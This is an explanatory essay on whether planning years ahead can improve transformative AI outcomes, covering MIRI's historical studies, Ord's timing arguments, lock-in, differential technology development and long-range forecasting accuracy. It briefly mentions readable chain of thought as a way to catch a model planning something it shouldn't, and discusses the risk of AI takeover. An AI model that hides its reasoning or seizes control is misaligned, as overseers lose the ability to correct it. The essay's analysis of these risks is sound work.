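# Whether planning in advance can make transformative AI go better when it may be many years away

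## What the question is and what counts as planning early

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who study it call their estimates of how long it will take to arrive "timelines", and a timeline is long if arrival is ten or more years away at the time of planning. Some researchers, funders and governments want to act now, even though the technology may be that far off, by researching its safety, making laws and treaties, or building institutions that could cope with it. People disagree about whether acting this early can do any good. Treaties and fields of research take many years to build, which is a reason to start early, but it is doubtful that anyone can predict so far in advance which ones will be needed.

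The dispute over whether early planning helps is older than AI. Scholars of technology policy use the term "anticipatory governance" for preparing rules, institutions and research while a technology is still emerging, without relying on one forecast. Technological determinists hold that technologies arrive when they become possible, in a form that deliberate choices barely change. If they are right, most early planning is wasted. Nobody can run an experiment comparing the coming decades with and without early planning, so much of the evidence comes from past attempts by physicists, biologists and others to act early on a technology or a danger.

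Lead time is the number of years between an action and the arrival of the technology or danger that the actor had in mind. People can only guess the lead time when they act. The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. He quite plausibly expected it to take fifteen years or more, according to *Examples of early action on risks* by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI.

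### Timing and character

An early action can change when a technology arrives. It can also change what form the technology takes, what safeguards it has and who controls it.

As an example of a change in timing, suppose the United States and China agree to ban building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and the ban holds for ten years. Superintelligence would then arrive about ten years later than it otherwise would have. An example of a change in character involves the "chain of thought", the written steps in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. People can read those steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Suppose developers come to see it as shameful to build models whose reasoning nobody can read, and stop trying to build them. Transformative AI might arrive in the same year as before, but people could inspect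 its reasoning.

Both examples come from Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, who argued for both measures in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Refusing to build AI with unreadable reasoning could also cause some delay, because that kind of reasoning may turn out to be more capable. And Ord concedes that a ban could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the legal limit, ready to race when the ban ends. That would also change who controls the technology, perhaps for the worse. So evidence that someone delayed a technology isn't enough to show whether they made things go better.

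Judging an early action in hindsight requires knowing whether the prediction was right, what people did about it, what changed as a result, and what would probably have happened anyway. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Estimating this effect is nearly always the hard part, because we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had acted.

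### The studies of 2013 and 2015

In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He wanted to answer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked how people should act on the conclusion that AI might be unfriendly to humans, given how little anyone knows about it. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) reports that Aaronson's objection rested on his belief that AI was probably several centuries away. Aaronson said that if he had put any significant weight on AI arriving within a few decades, his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly have been different.

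Muehlhauser therefore came up with a harder objection. Even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century, how can anyone know so far in advance what to do about it? He asked Jonah Sinick, who had earlier published an email exchange of his with the charity evaluator GiveWell, to make the objection as strong as he could, mainly using historical cases.

The claim being tested was that people can hardly ever push a specific distant event in a good direction through a highly targeted action taken today. The action might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. Muehlhauser saw that this would count against his own institute, MIRI, which was doing mathematical research on how to make a future AI friendly. Such research is targeted work, useful only if the predicted danger takes roughly the predicted form. If the claim holds, the money should go instead to general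 capacity, meaning people, skills, institutions and influence that can be applied to whatever problem appears. MIRI was in effect paying for a test of its own mission, and it committed beforehand to publishing the emails with only minor editing.

First impressions in the emails often turned out to be wrong. Sinick began with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resource depletion. He dismissed it because its authors were young and seemed to have missed the obvious point that one resource can substitute for another, and he declared the investigation complete. Muehlhauser replied that they had learned nothing, since they hadn't checked what the book predicted. Sinick then read most of it and found that it discusses substitution at length and makes very few strong claims. Both critics and defenders had misdescribed the book for forty years. Anyone who grades old forecasts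 by their reputation is likely to make the same mistake.

Early planners did worse in Sinick's other cases. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide would warm the earth, and his equation has held up. But he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to benefit humanity. Most people ignored him. If they had burned more coal on his advice, they would have done harm, even though his physics was right. In the 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener lobbied trade unions to act against an unemployment crisis worse than the Great Depression, which he expected automation to cause. The crisis had not come by 2013.

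The most hopeful story came from Lant Pritchett, a development economist, but Sinick found no source or contact who could confirm it. Pritchett told GiveWell that the Ford Foundation set up a think tank in India ten years before the country's 1991 financial crisis. He said the think tank seemed to achieve nothing during those years, but influenced most of the key people who then handled the crisis well. If true, this is a good example of general capacity proving useful years after it was built.

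In September 2013, MIRI published its findings so far in *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* and drew no confident conclusions from so few cases. Sinick had set Szilárd aside on the grounds that the destructive potential of a chain reaction was obvious and the Nazis were already in power. A later survey by AI Impacts rated Szilárd above every other case it scored. Sinick had read little more than the Wikipedia article and its references about the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for moving genes between organisms.

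The list also had a selection problem. Sinick had posted it on the web forum LessWrong, as JonahS (2013), in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, and asked readers for more cases. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, replied that many of the cases were famous because somebody had been prescient or had made a difference. He wrote that this made the ratio of successes to failures in the list almost meaningless, though systematic differences between the successes and the failures could still be interesting. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong, but Shulman's point seems right. It also applies to any later collection of famous cases, which can show how early action works or fails but gives very little evidence of how often it does either.

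Two years later, Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, wrote long reports on Szilárd and Asilomar, beginning with *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015). People who favoured early work on AI had been citing both episodes as proof that far-sighted scientists can head off a danger. Grace set out to check whether the familiar stories were true, and then whether they held any lesson for AI. For the Asilomar report she interviewed Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the scientists involved, and the geneticist George Church. MIRI's *New report* (October 2015), which announced the Szilárd study, warned that nobody had independently vetted the study's conclusions.

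### Six features that make early work look unpromising

MIRI's *New report* (June 2015) lists one more interview for the Asilomar study, with Alexander Berger of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Berger supplied what the 2013 project had lacked, a description of the kind of early action that ought to worry people who work on AI. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) credits him with the criteria, which come to six features:

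- **Novelty.** The danger is relatively unlike anything people have dealt with before, so they can't reuse an old solution.
- **Low scientific concern.** Highly credentialed and credible scientists are not very worried, which leaves the planners short of help and may also be a sign that they are mistaken.
- **Complex prediction.** The action makes sense only if a fairly complicated forecast comes true, more complicated than, say, the basic physics of climate change.
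- **Specific solution.** The work helps against the predicted danger and little else; it yields no basic research or general capacity that people would be glad of anyway.
- **Little feedback.** The planners get one attempt, with hardly any evidence before the danger arrives on whether their preparation is working.
- **Early action.** The first steps come fifteen years or more before the date at which the planners expect the danger.

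One argument for pessimism is that efforts to make AI safe will probably fail because they seem to have all six of these features, and very few successful efforts in history have had all six. AI Impacts objects that such successes may be rare either because people tried and failed or because hardly anyone tried. The pessimism would be justified only if people had repeatedly tried and failed.

The features do more harm in combination than separately. Suppose a plan works only if four independent guesses about the future are all correct, and each has a 70 percent chance. All four will be correct about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). If the solution is specific, the work is useless in the other 76 percent of futures, whereas general capacity would still be of some use. With good feedback, the planners could notice a wrong guess after a few years and change course, so the guesses need not all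 be right at the outset. A case in which people acted very early but got regular feedback is therefore weak evidence that AI work without feedback can succeed.

Each feature is a matter of degree. The fifteen years are counted to the date the planners expected, not the actual date, so Szilárd's patent can qualify even though the bomb came eleven years later. Berger's fifteen-year threshold is also stricter than the ten years that make a timeline long. A plan made in 2026 for AI that arrives in 2038 has a long timeline but falls three years short of Berger's threshold.

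### Who still expects a long wait

That date of 2038 is Ord's median, meaning he thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. He told Wiblin that by this term he means systems capable enough to take over the world if they wanted to, with science and technology moving twice as fast as before. He chose that threshold because he wants to know the deadline for useful work. He also could not rule out arrival within nine months, so he wants people to spread their work across early and late dates.

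Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known forecasters with short timelines. On Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's estimates imply a 28 percent chance that transformative AI arrives during the present US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, a 35 percent chance for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that, and 24 percent for anything later. His midpoint therefore falls before 2033.

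Some of those who warn most strongly about AI give no date for when dangerous AI will be developed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the situation with Szilárd's 1939 letter to the US government. Szilárd could warn that atomic weapons were possible, but he could not have known that the first test was six years away.

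Any such date depends on what counts as arrival. A system might outperform professionals on tests for years before its effect on the world rivals that of the industrial revolution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of AI applications from their diffusion through society, and argues that diffusion is slow wherever safety is critical. Ord also expects a lag. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job, and guesses that it would need six months to twenty years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the work. Measuring AI systems won't resolve every disagreement. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who dispute whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform society disagree mostly about the philosophy of technological change, and much less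 about the machines.

Kokotajlo is one of the people most inclined to expect AI soon, yet he puts 24 percent on dates after January 2037, which is more than ten years from October 2026. A reader who shares his estimates still has reason to care about long timelines, because very few plans can reasonably ignore a one-in-four chance.

Short timelines also make some early work easier to judge. When MIRI commissioned Sinick's study in 2013, it said its aim was research that would help with AI events at least a few decades away. If transformative AI arrives as early as autumn 2028, work from 2013 will have had a lead time of fifteen years, and people can already examine what became of it.

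## Why work done years ahead might help

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in her first Substack post that people who expected powerful AI within ten or twenty years used to argue for starting at once because preparations are slow. But this argument doesn't help someone decide whether to spend a year researching, recruiting or waiting.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared the value of an hour's work now with the value of an hour's work decades later. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, and AI was one of the main examples Ord had in mind.

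### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that work on policy would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

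Other kinds of work also benefit from being done early. Course setting means finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction, and redirecting them if they are. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it should be training generalists, more effort is wasted each year until someone notices. Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or good habits that last and take little effort to maintain. A degree is worth more at 22 than at 60 because the graduate has more years to use it. An organisation can also improve itself, for instance by making its collapse less likely.

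Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. People can invest money, or recruit others who then recruit still more. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred hours later. That is optimistic but not absurd, since a movement growing 20 percent a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its focus or its values, or collapse. He found it quite plausible that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value as an ordinary hour.

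The last of Ord's reasons for starting early is serial depth. Some tasks have stages that people must finish in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end won't help much. The older argument that Toner describes relies heavily on this, but Ord was less certain of it than of anything else in his essay. The examples he knew from business involved lead times of a couple of years at most. If research on AI is similar, serial depth is a reason to start a few years before the deadline but only a weak reason to start several decades before it.

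Ord, writing with 25 to 35 years in mind, concluded that people should put more of the next decade into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the specific research for the decades after that. He made exceptions for early research needed to find out whether a danger is real, to make the subject respectable among academics, or to give recruits and donors something concrete to look at. Such research can be worth doing even if nobody uses the results, but that also makes it easy to defend research that achieves nothing.

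### A worked example

The following figures are invented, only to show how strongly the answer depends on the time left. Suppose specific work loses half its value for every 8 years of lead time, because people understand the problem less well the earlier they tackle it, and an hour spent on growth produces capacity that grows by 10 percent a year. Call an hour of specific work done just before the deadline a "late hour". With T years left, an hour of specific work is worth 0.5^(T/8) late hours, and an hour spent on growth yields 1.1^T late hours.

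| Years to go | An hour of specific work | An hour spent on growth | The same, if growth stops after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With 25 years to go, growth is more than 90 times as valuable as specific work. With 5 years to go, it is only about 2.5 times as valuable, and a slightly lower growth rate or a slightly better understanding of the problem could make specific work the better choice. The middle row roughly matches the position of someone in 2026 who plans for Ord's median date of 2038.

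Growth that stops early cuts the long-range figure from 10.8 to 2.6, and even 2.6 may be too high. The last column assumes that the extra hour leaves the movement permanently larger. But a movement may stop growing because it has recruited nearly everyone who was ever likely to join, in which case extra recruiting at the start only gets it to the same maximum size sooner. At 10 percent growth a year, an early effort that makes the movement 1 percent larger gets it there about five weeks sooner. If AI arrives ten years after the movement reaches that size, the movement will be no larger than it would have been without the effort. Ord saw this problem and suggested treating growth that soon levels off as a form of self-improvement, whose value comes from the years people spend at the higher level.

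Real growth rates are hard to estimate. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Its members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and many of them work on AI risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) acknowledges that such a movement can also fizzle out or drift away from its values. Growth of 25 percent a year for 25 years would turn an hour into about 265 hours, but it would also turn a community of 10,000 people into one of more than 2.6 million, so plans shouldn't rely on it.

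### When nobody knows the deadline

The table gives a separate answer for each date, but planners don't know which date is right. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this uncertainty favours doing more of the specific work now than Ord's essay suggests. If AI arrives in fifty years, several generations of researchers will have had a chance to make it safe, but if it arrives soon, only the people working now can help. Their work is therefore a much larger share of the total if AI arrives soon.

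In his model, nobody knows how hard the problem is, so doubling the work from 1,000 hours to 2,000 raises the chance of success about as much as doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000. An extra hour is therefore worth less the more work other people will do, and its value is proportional to 1 divided by the total hours.

Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI that arrives "soon", within twenty years, with work aimed at AI that arrives "later", in the fifty years after that. He collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guess was that soon was only 0.22 times as likely as later. But the researchers thought that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and that the later case would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying the three figures gives

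0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so an extra hour of direct work was worth about three times as much if it was aimed at the less likely, earlier date.

That calculation assumes that work today doesn't attract more work tomorrow. Cotton-Barratt built a second model with the opposite assumption, that anyone who raises the total work on a problem by 1 percent today keeps it 1 percent higher permanently, as in a movement that grows without limit. A 1 percent rise adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total is, so the date no longer matters. The value of work on each case then depends on how likely that case is and how much work people have already done on it, since the same effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much past work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later case is worth about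 1.5 times as much as work on the soon case.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and that they gave weak support for more work on early arrival. The support does seem weak, because the guesses behind it vary so widely. Guesses for how much more work the later case would receive ran from 1.4 times to 30 times, and the first model's result is 0.12 with the lowest guess for every figure and 153 with the highest. The likelihoods have also changed since 2015. Cotton-Barratt counted arrival by 2035 as "soon", and Kokotajlo's estimates give a 63 percent chance of arrival before February 2033. That makes the early case at least 1.7 times as likely as the later one, which equals the highest guess anyone gave Cotton-Barratt for that ratio.

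Diminishing returns also change the worked example. If the whole field grows by 10 percent a year, it will be 10.8 times its present size after 25 years, and each hour of work then will add only 1/10.8 as much to the chance of success as an hour in today's field. The 10.8 hours gained from growth therefore do about as much good as one hour does today. The same is true over 5 years, so growth work is worth roughly the same whether AI arrives in 5 years or 25. On the same scale, specific work is worth about 0.4 if AI arrives in 5 years and about 0.01 if it arrives in 25. On these invented figures, someone doing specific work should aim at the early date unless the late one is nearly 40 times as likely.

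Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect the possibility that AI arrives soon, because they hate to look foolish. If a danger has a 1 percent chance of arriving soon, the people who prepare for it will almost certainly seem to have wasted twenty years of their lives. But he also saw a risk in preparing too much for early arrival. If this convinces the public that AI is about to arrive, a long wait may discredit the people who will still be needed later.

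### How an early choice can last

In the arguments so far, early work helps by supplying labour for later. An early choice can also matter directly, by settling what form a technology takes. W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, worked out when to expect this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagined an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and nobody minds which side of the road to drive on. People start out on both sides. Once one side is clearly ahead, other drivers find it safer and switch to it, until everybody drives there. A small event, such as a dog running into the road, may decide which side wins.

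In his formal model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in a random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. This can happen because users find out how to improve a machine, for example. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives a different reason for railways, which is that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the lines it connects with use the same gauge.

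Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 points and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 point to it. As long as neither technology leads by more than 10 buyers, everyone follows their own preference, and the lead moves up and down like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Once A leads by 11, even people who prefer B do better by choosing A, so everyone buys A from then on. On average, it takes 121 buyers for one technology to win this way.

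If somebody gets the first five buyers to choose A, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 73 percent. The same push is useless later. When A leads by 100, even a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 90 points to choose it. The best argument for acting early on a technology's character is that a small effort may be enough before the market settles, while a very large one may fail afterwards. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that buyers who try to anticipate one another's choices can make the effect worse.

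Some technologies behave differently. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the best sites for dams. Arthur showed that when returns diminish in this way, small early events average out and an early push fades. Even where returns increase, the worse of two technologies may win, and an observer can't predict the winner from what buyers want and what each technology costs. So early planners may be able to influence which technology wins without knowing which one they should favor.

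The standard example is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core and slow down neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that experts considered light water inferior to other designs, and that it dominates the market largely because of early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy did much of that development for its submarines. It had good reasons to choose water, according to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*: neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor can be small enough for a submarine, and naval crews already knew how to run water systems.

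Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, then needed a civilian power station quickly. The Physics Today opinion piece *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how his team adapted a naval design for the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and had it working in less than four years. Other light-water plants followed, and companies got better at building them.

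The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) attributes light water's dominance mainly to merit. The government tried several alternatives, and light water ran most economically and reliably in its experiments and demonstration plants. Both accounts may be correct. Engineers had already spent years improving light-water reactors for ships, so the tests compared a developed technology with less developed ones. They showed which reactor was best at the time, but not which would have been best if the government had spent equally on all. US utilities bought nearly all their reactors between 1963 and 1975, which left little time for an alternative to catch up.

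The reactor is fairly good evidence that an early choice can last for decades, but poor evidence that anyone can make such a choice wisely, because the navy chose it to power submarines. If AI developers built their tools and safety checks around models whose reasoning people can read, as Ord hopes, switching to unreadable models might become expensive in a similar way. Whether AI has increasing returns of that sort is uncertain, and a large enough gain in performance could outweigh the cost of switching.

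### Changing the order of inventions

Planners can also try to influence which of two inventions comes first. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He called this differential technological development, though most writers now say "differential technology development".

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a good defence against it in 25. The world would then be exposed for five years. If each of those years carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be a little under 10 percent. Developing the defence five years sooner would remove that risk, as would a ban that delayed the dangerous technology by five years. A slowdown that delayed both by ten years would still leave a five-year gap.

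This kind of planning needs less foresight than most, because it doesn't depend on knowing when the technologies will arrive. A planner only has to judge which technology is dangerous, which one protects against it, and which is likely to come first. These judgements can still be wrong, because the same research often advances both the danger and the protection. For example, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also makes it a better product, which attracts more investment and may bring the danger closer.

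### Planning for many possible dates

Ord returned to the question of timing in March 2026 in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. He now thinks there is an 80 percent chance that transformative AI will take between 3 and 100 years to arrive. He argues that nobody should plan around a single year, because well-informed people disagree so much. He also argues against waiting for the experts to agree, because they probably won't until the events have begun, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

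Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for the early arrival of transformative AI. He worries that people who already work on AI risk make the opposite mistake. They may have moved from guarding against early arrival to betting on it, which leads them to undervalue slow work such as founding a field of research, taking a PhD or rising through a government department. A book, for example, needs about five years to have a real effect, and he sees roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so writing one keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that about half the time it will still be their best option after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

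Ord's evidence that slow projects can pay off comes mostly from his own experience. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. AI governance was little more than one researcher's plan when Ord heard of it ten years ago, and it now employs hundreds of people. These examples show that such growth is possible, but Ord picked successes, so Shulman's objection to lists of famous cases applies to them too.

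He also discusses nearsightedness more concretely than he did in 2014. Nine years before the essay, there were no large language models. In another nine years, the leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from governments. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians will lose value if transformative AI takes that long, while ideas that seem politically hopeless today may become practical.

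Some readers accept nearly all of this and still think most people should work on the case where AI arrives soon, because few people are working on it, the world it concerns looks much like the present one, and the danger is probably greater if AI arrives before anyone is ready. They also tend to think early arrival is more likely than Ord does. Their most important claim is that work for early arrival stays useful if AI arrives later, whereas long-term projects are of little use if it arrives soon. This is plausible for safety research, since the people who do it gain skills they can use later, but less plausible for a student who gives up a degree. Haste can also do harm. Founders may decide that AI is coming soon and that they must lead its development to make it safe, and end up bringing it closer.

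Two months before Ord's essay, Forethought compared how much the same effort would achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It pointed out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. It roughly guessed that this future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if full automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because the earlier transition would be more sudden, making it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

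They thought experienced researchers who can start at once might well manage that. They thought donors probably couldn't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums, and advised them to plan for dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, they tentatively favoured even later dates. They admitted that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their advice to donors is more reliable than their numbers, because it rests mostly on how long it takes to hire and train people.

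## The objection that early efforts are futile

The case for early work assumes that people can know enough, ten years or more in advance, to do something useful, and that its effects will last until the technology arrives. Critics doubt this for several reasons. The future may be too unclear to plan for. The technology may take much the same form whatever anyone does. People may understand it only when it has become too hard to change. Later researchers, perhaps with help from AI, may do in a month what takes years now. Each argument needs its own answer, since a plan that avoids one of these problems may still fail because of another.

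### Forecasting ten years or more ahead

Someone who plans in 2026 for AI that arrives in 2040 has to guess who will build it, how it will work and what is likely to go wrong. If experts can't beat chance that far ahead, a plan that depends on such guesses will succeed only by luck. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' political forecasts, once made a claim that supports this objection. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes him as saying there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from some lucky hits.

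Muehlhauser had left MIRI by then and was working for Open Philanthropy, which makes long-range forecasts when it decides on grants. He looked for old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, and for studies that had scored them, and concluded that he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score. Forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but didn't say whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, when the true figure was about 370.

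Even the precise forecasts seldom came with a probability. Without one, we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated at 50 percent confidence or overconfident at 90 percent. Muehlhauser also usually couldn't tell how hard the questions had been, and anyone can get a good record by predicting only what is obvious. The forecasters had little reason to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check their answers.

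In 2013, Fye and colleagues scored a large collection of old forecasts and concluded that the long-term ones did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser didn't find their model of a random guess convincing. He also looked again at Tetlock's early results, which people sometimes cite to show that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Accuracy did fall, but less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. So in 2019 neither side had much evidence beyond anecdotes.

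Better evidence came when the oldest forecasts from Tetlock's own research could be checked. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and another 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

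This is what they thought, on average, about the next 25 years:

| | Probability given to events that happened | Probability given to events that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 72% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% |

Both groups could tell likely events from unlikely ones 25 years ahead. The specialists were clearly better on questions about nuclear weapons, but expertise made no difference on questions about borders. The researchers wrote in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, that the nuclear result surprised them.

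Tetlock and his colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Over 25 years the nuclear specialists averaged 0.05 and the other forecasters 0.08. Giving every candidate a 12 percent chance, the true rate of change, would have scored 0.10, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. On borders both groups scored 0.15, only slightly better than the 0.17 they would have scored by using the true rate. As they forecast further ahead, their errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast as their errors on nuclear weapons.

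When the specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the other forecasters. So they didn't do well simply by predicting proliferation often.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They deliberately chose slow-moving questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. People answered quickly, at about one country a minute, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The nuclear result also rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the other two had weapons programmes that the specialists knew about. The specialists showed skill in predicting where a process already under way was likely to lead, which is different from the skill of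 foreseeing a kind of machine that nobody has built.

Some of the processes behind AI are under way too. Allan Dafoe, then head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that scaling laws seem to let people predict years ahead how large AI models will be and how well they will do on some measures. A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources that go into a model and its performance. But forecasting a model's size is of limited help in predicting what it will do wrong.

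A good record on ordinary questions also gives little assurance that a forecaster will be right about rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent, on average, and the non-specialists put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out by 2007. Tetlock and his colleagues conclude that a surprise will always make the best forecasters look bad if they took the risk less seriously than everyone else did.

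Forecasters also tended to underestimate how fast risk adds up. If something has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

Most people who started at 10 percent or more gave a lower figure for 25 years than this formula implies. Planners who make the same mistake will neglect dangers that look small in any one year.

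The best reply to the objection is that a useful plan often needs much less than a full prediction. In 1997, a government could prepare for a nuclear-armed North Korea knowing only that North Korea was far more likely than Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons, without knowing that the first test would come in 2006. Governments also reform taxes and pensions based on population projections that may well be wrong. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, takes this as a reason to state the uncertainty of such forecasts openly.

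That reply works when planners can rank the dangers and prepare for several of them. It is a weak defense of the kind of plan that worried Berger, which makes sense only if a complicated forecast comes true. The objection still seems right about those plans, however methodical the forecaster, because nothing in Tetlock's results suggests that anyone can predict several linked details of a new technology 25 years ahead.

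### Technologies that arrive anyway

A determinist can accept that people sometimes see what is coming but deny that it helps them. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and it ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

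Their best evidence is the record of simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that this was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were what needed explaining.

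Barnett and his co-authors see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They also point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, taxes, a hereditary nobility and a professional army, much like the Spanish. The two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

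The record of simultaneous inventions is good evidence that a single inventor rarely matters much. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. But Bell and Gray were both trying to build one, and nobody was trying to stop them. The record is much weaker evidence about what happens when most of the people who could build something decide not to, or when the governments that would have to pay for it refuse. It is also biased, because it leaves out technologies that people could have built but never did.

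In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago gives examples of technologies that people could have used but didn't. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never built carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draft animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine to track the heavens, and no machine as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century. Delays that long are possible, though it is hard to imagine one between two rival companies today.

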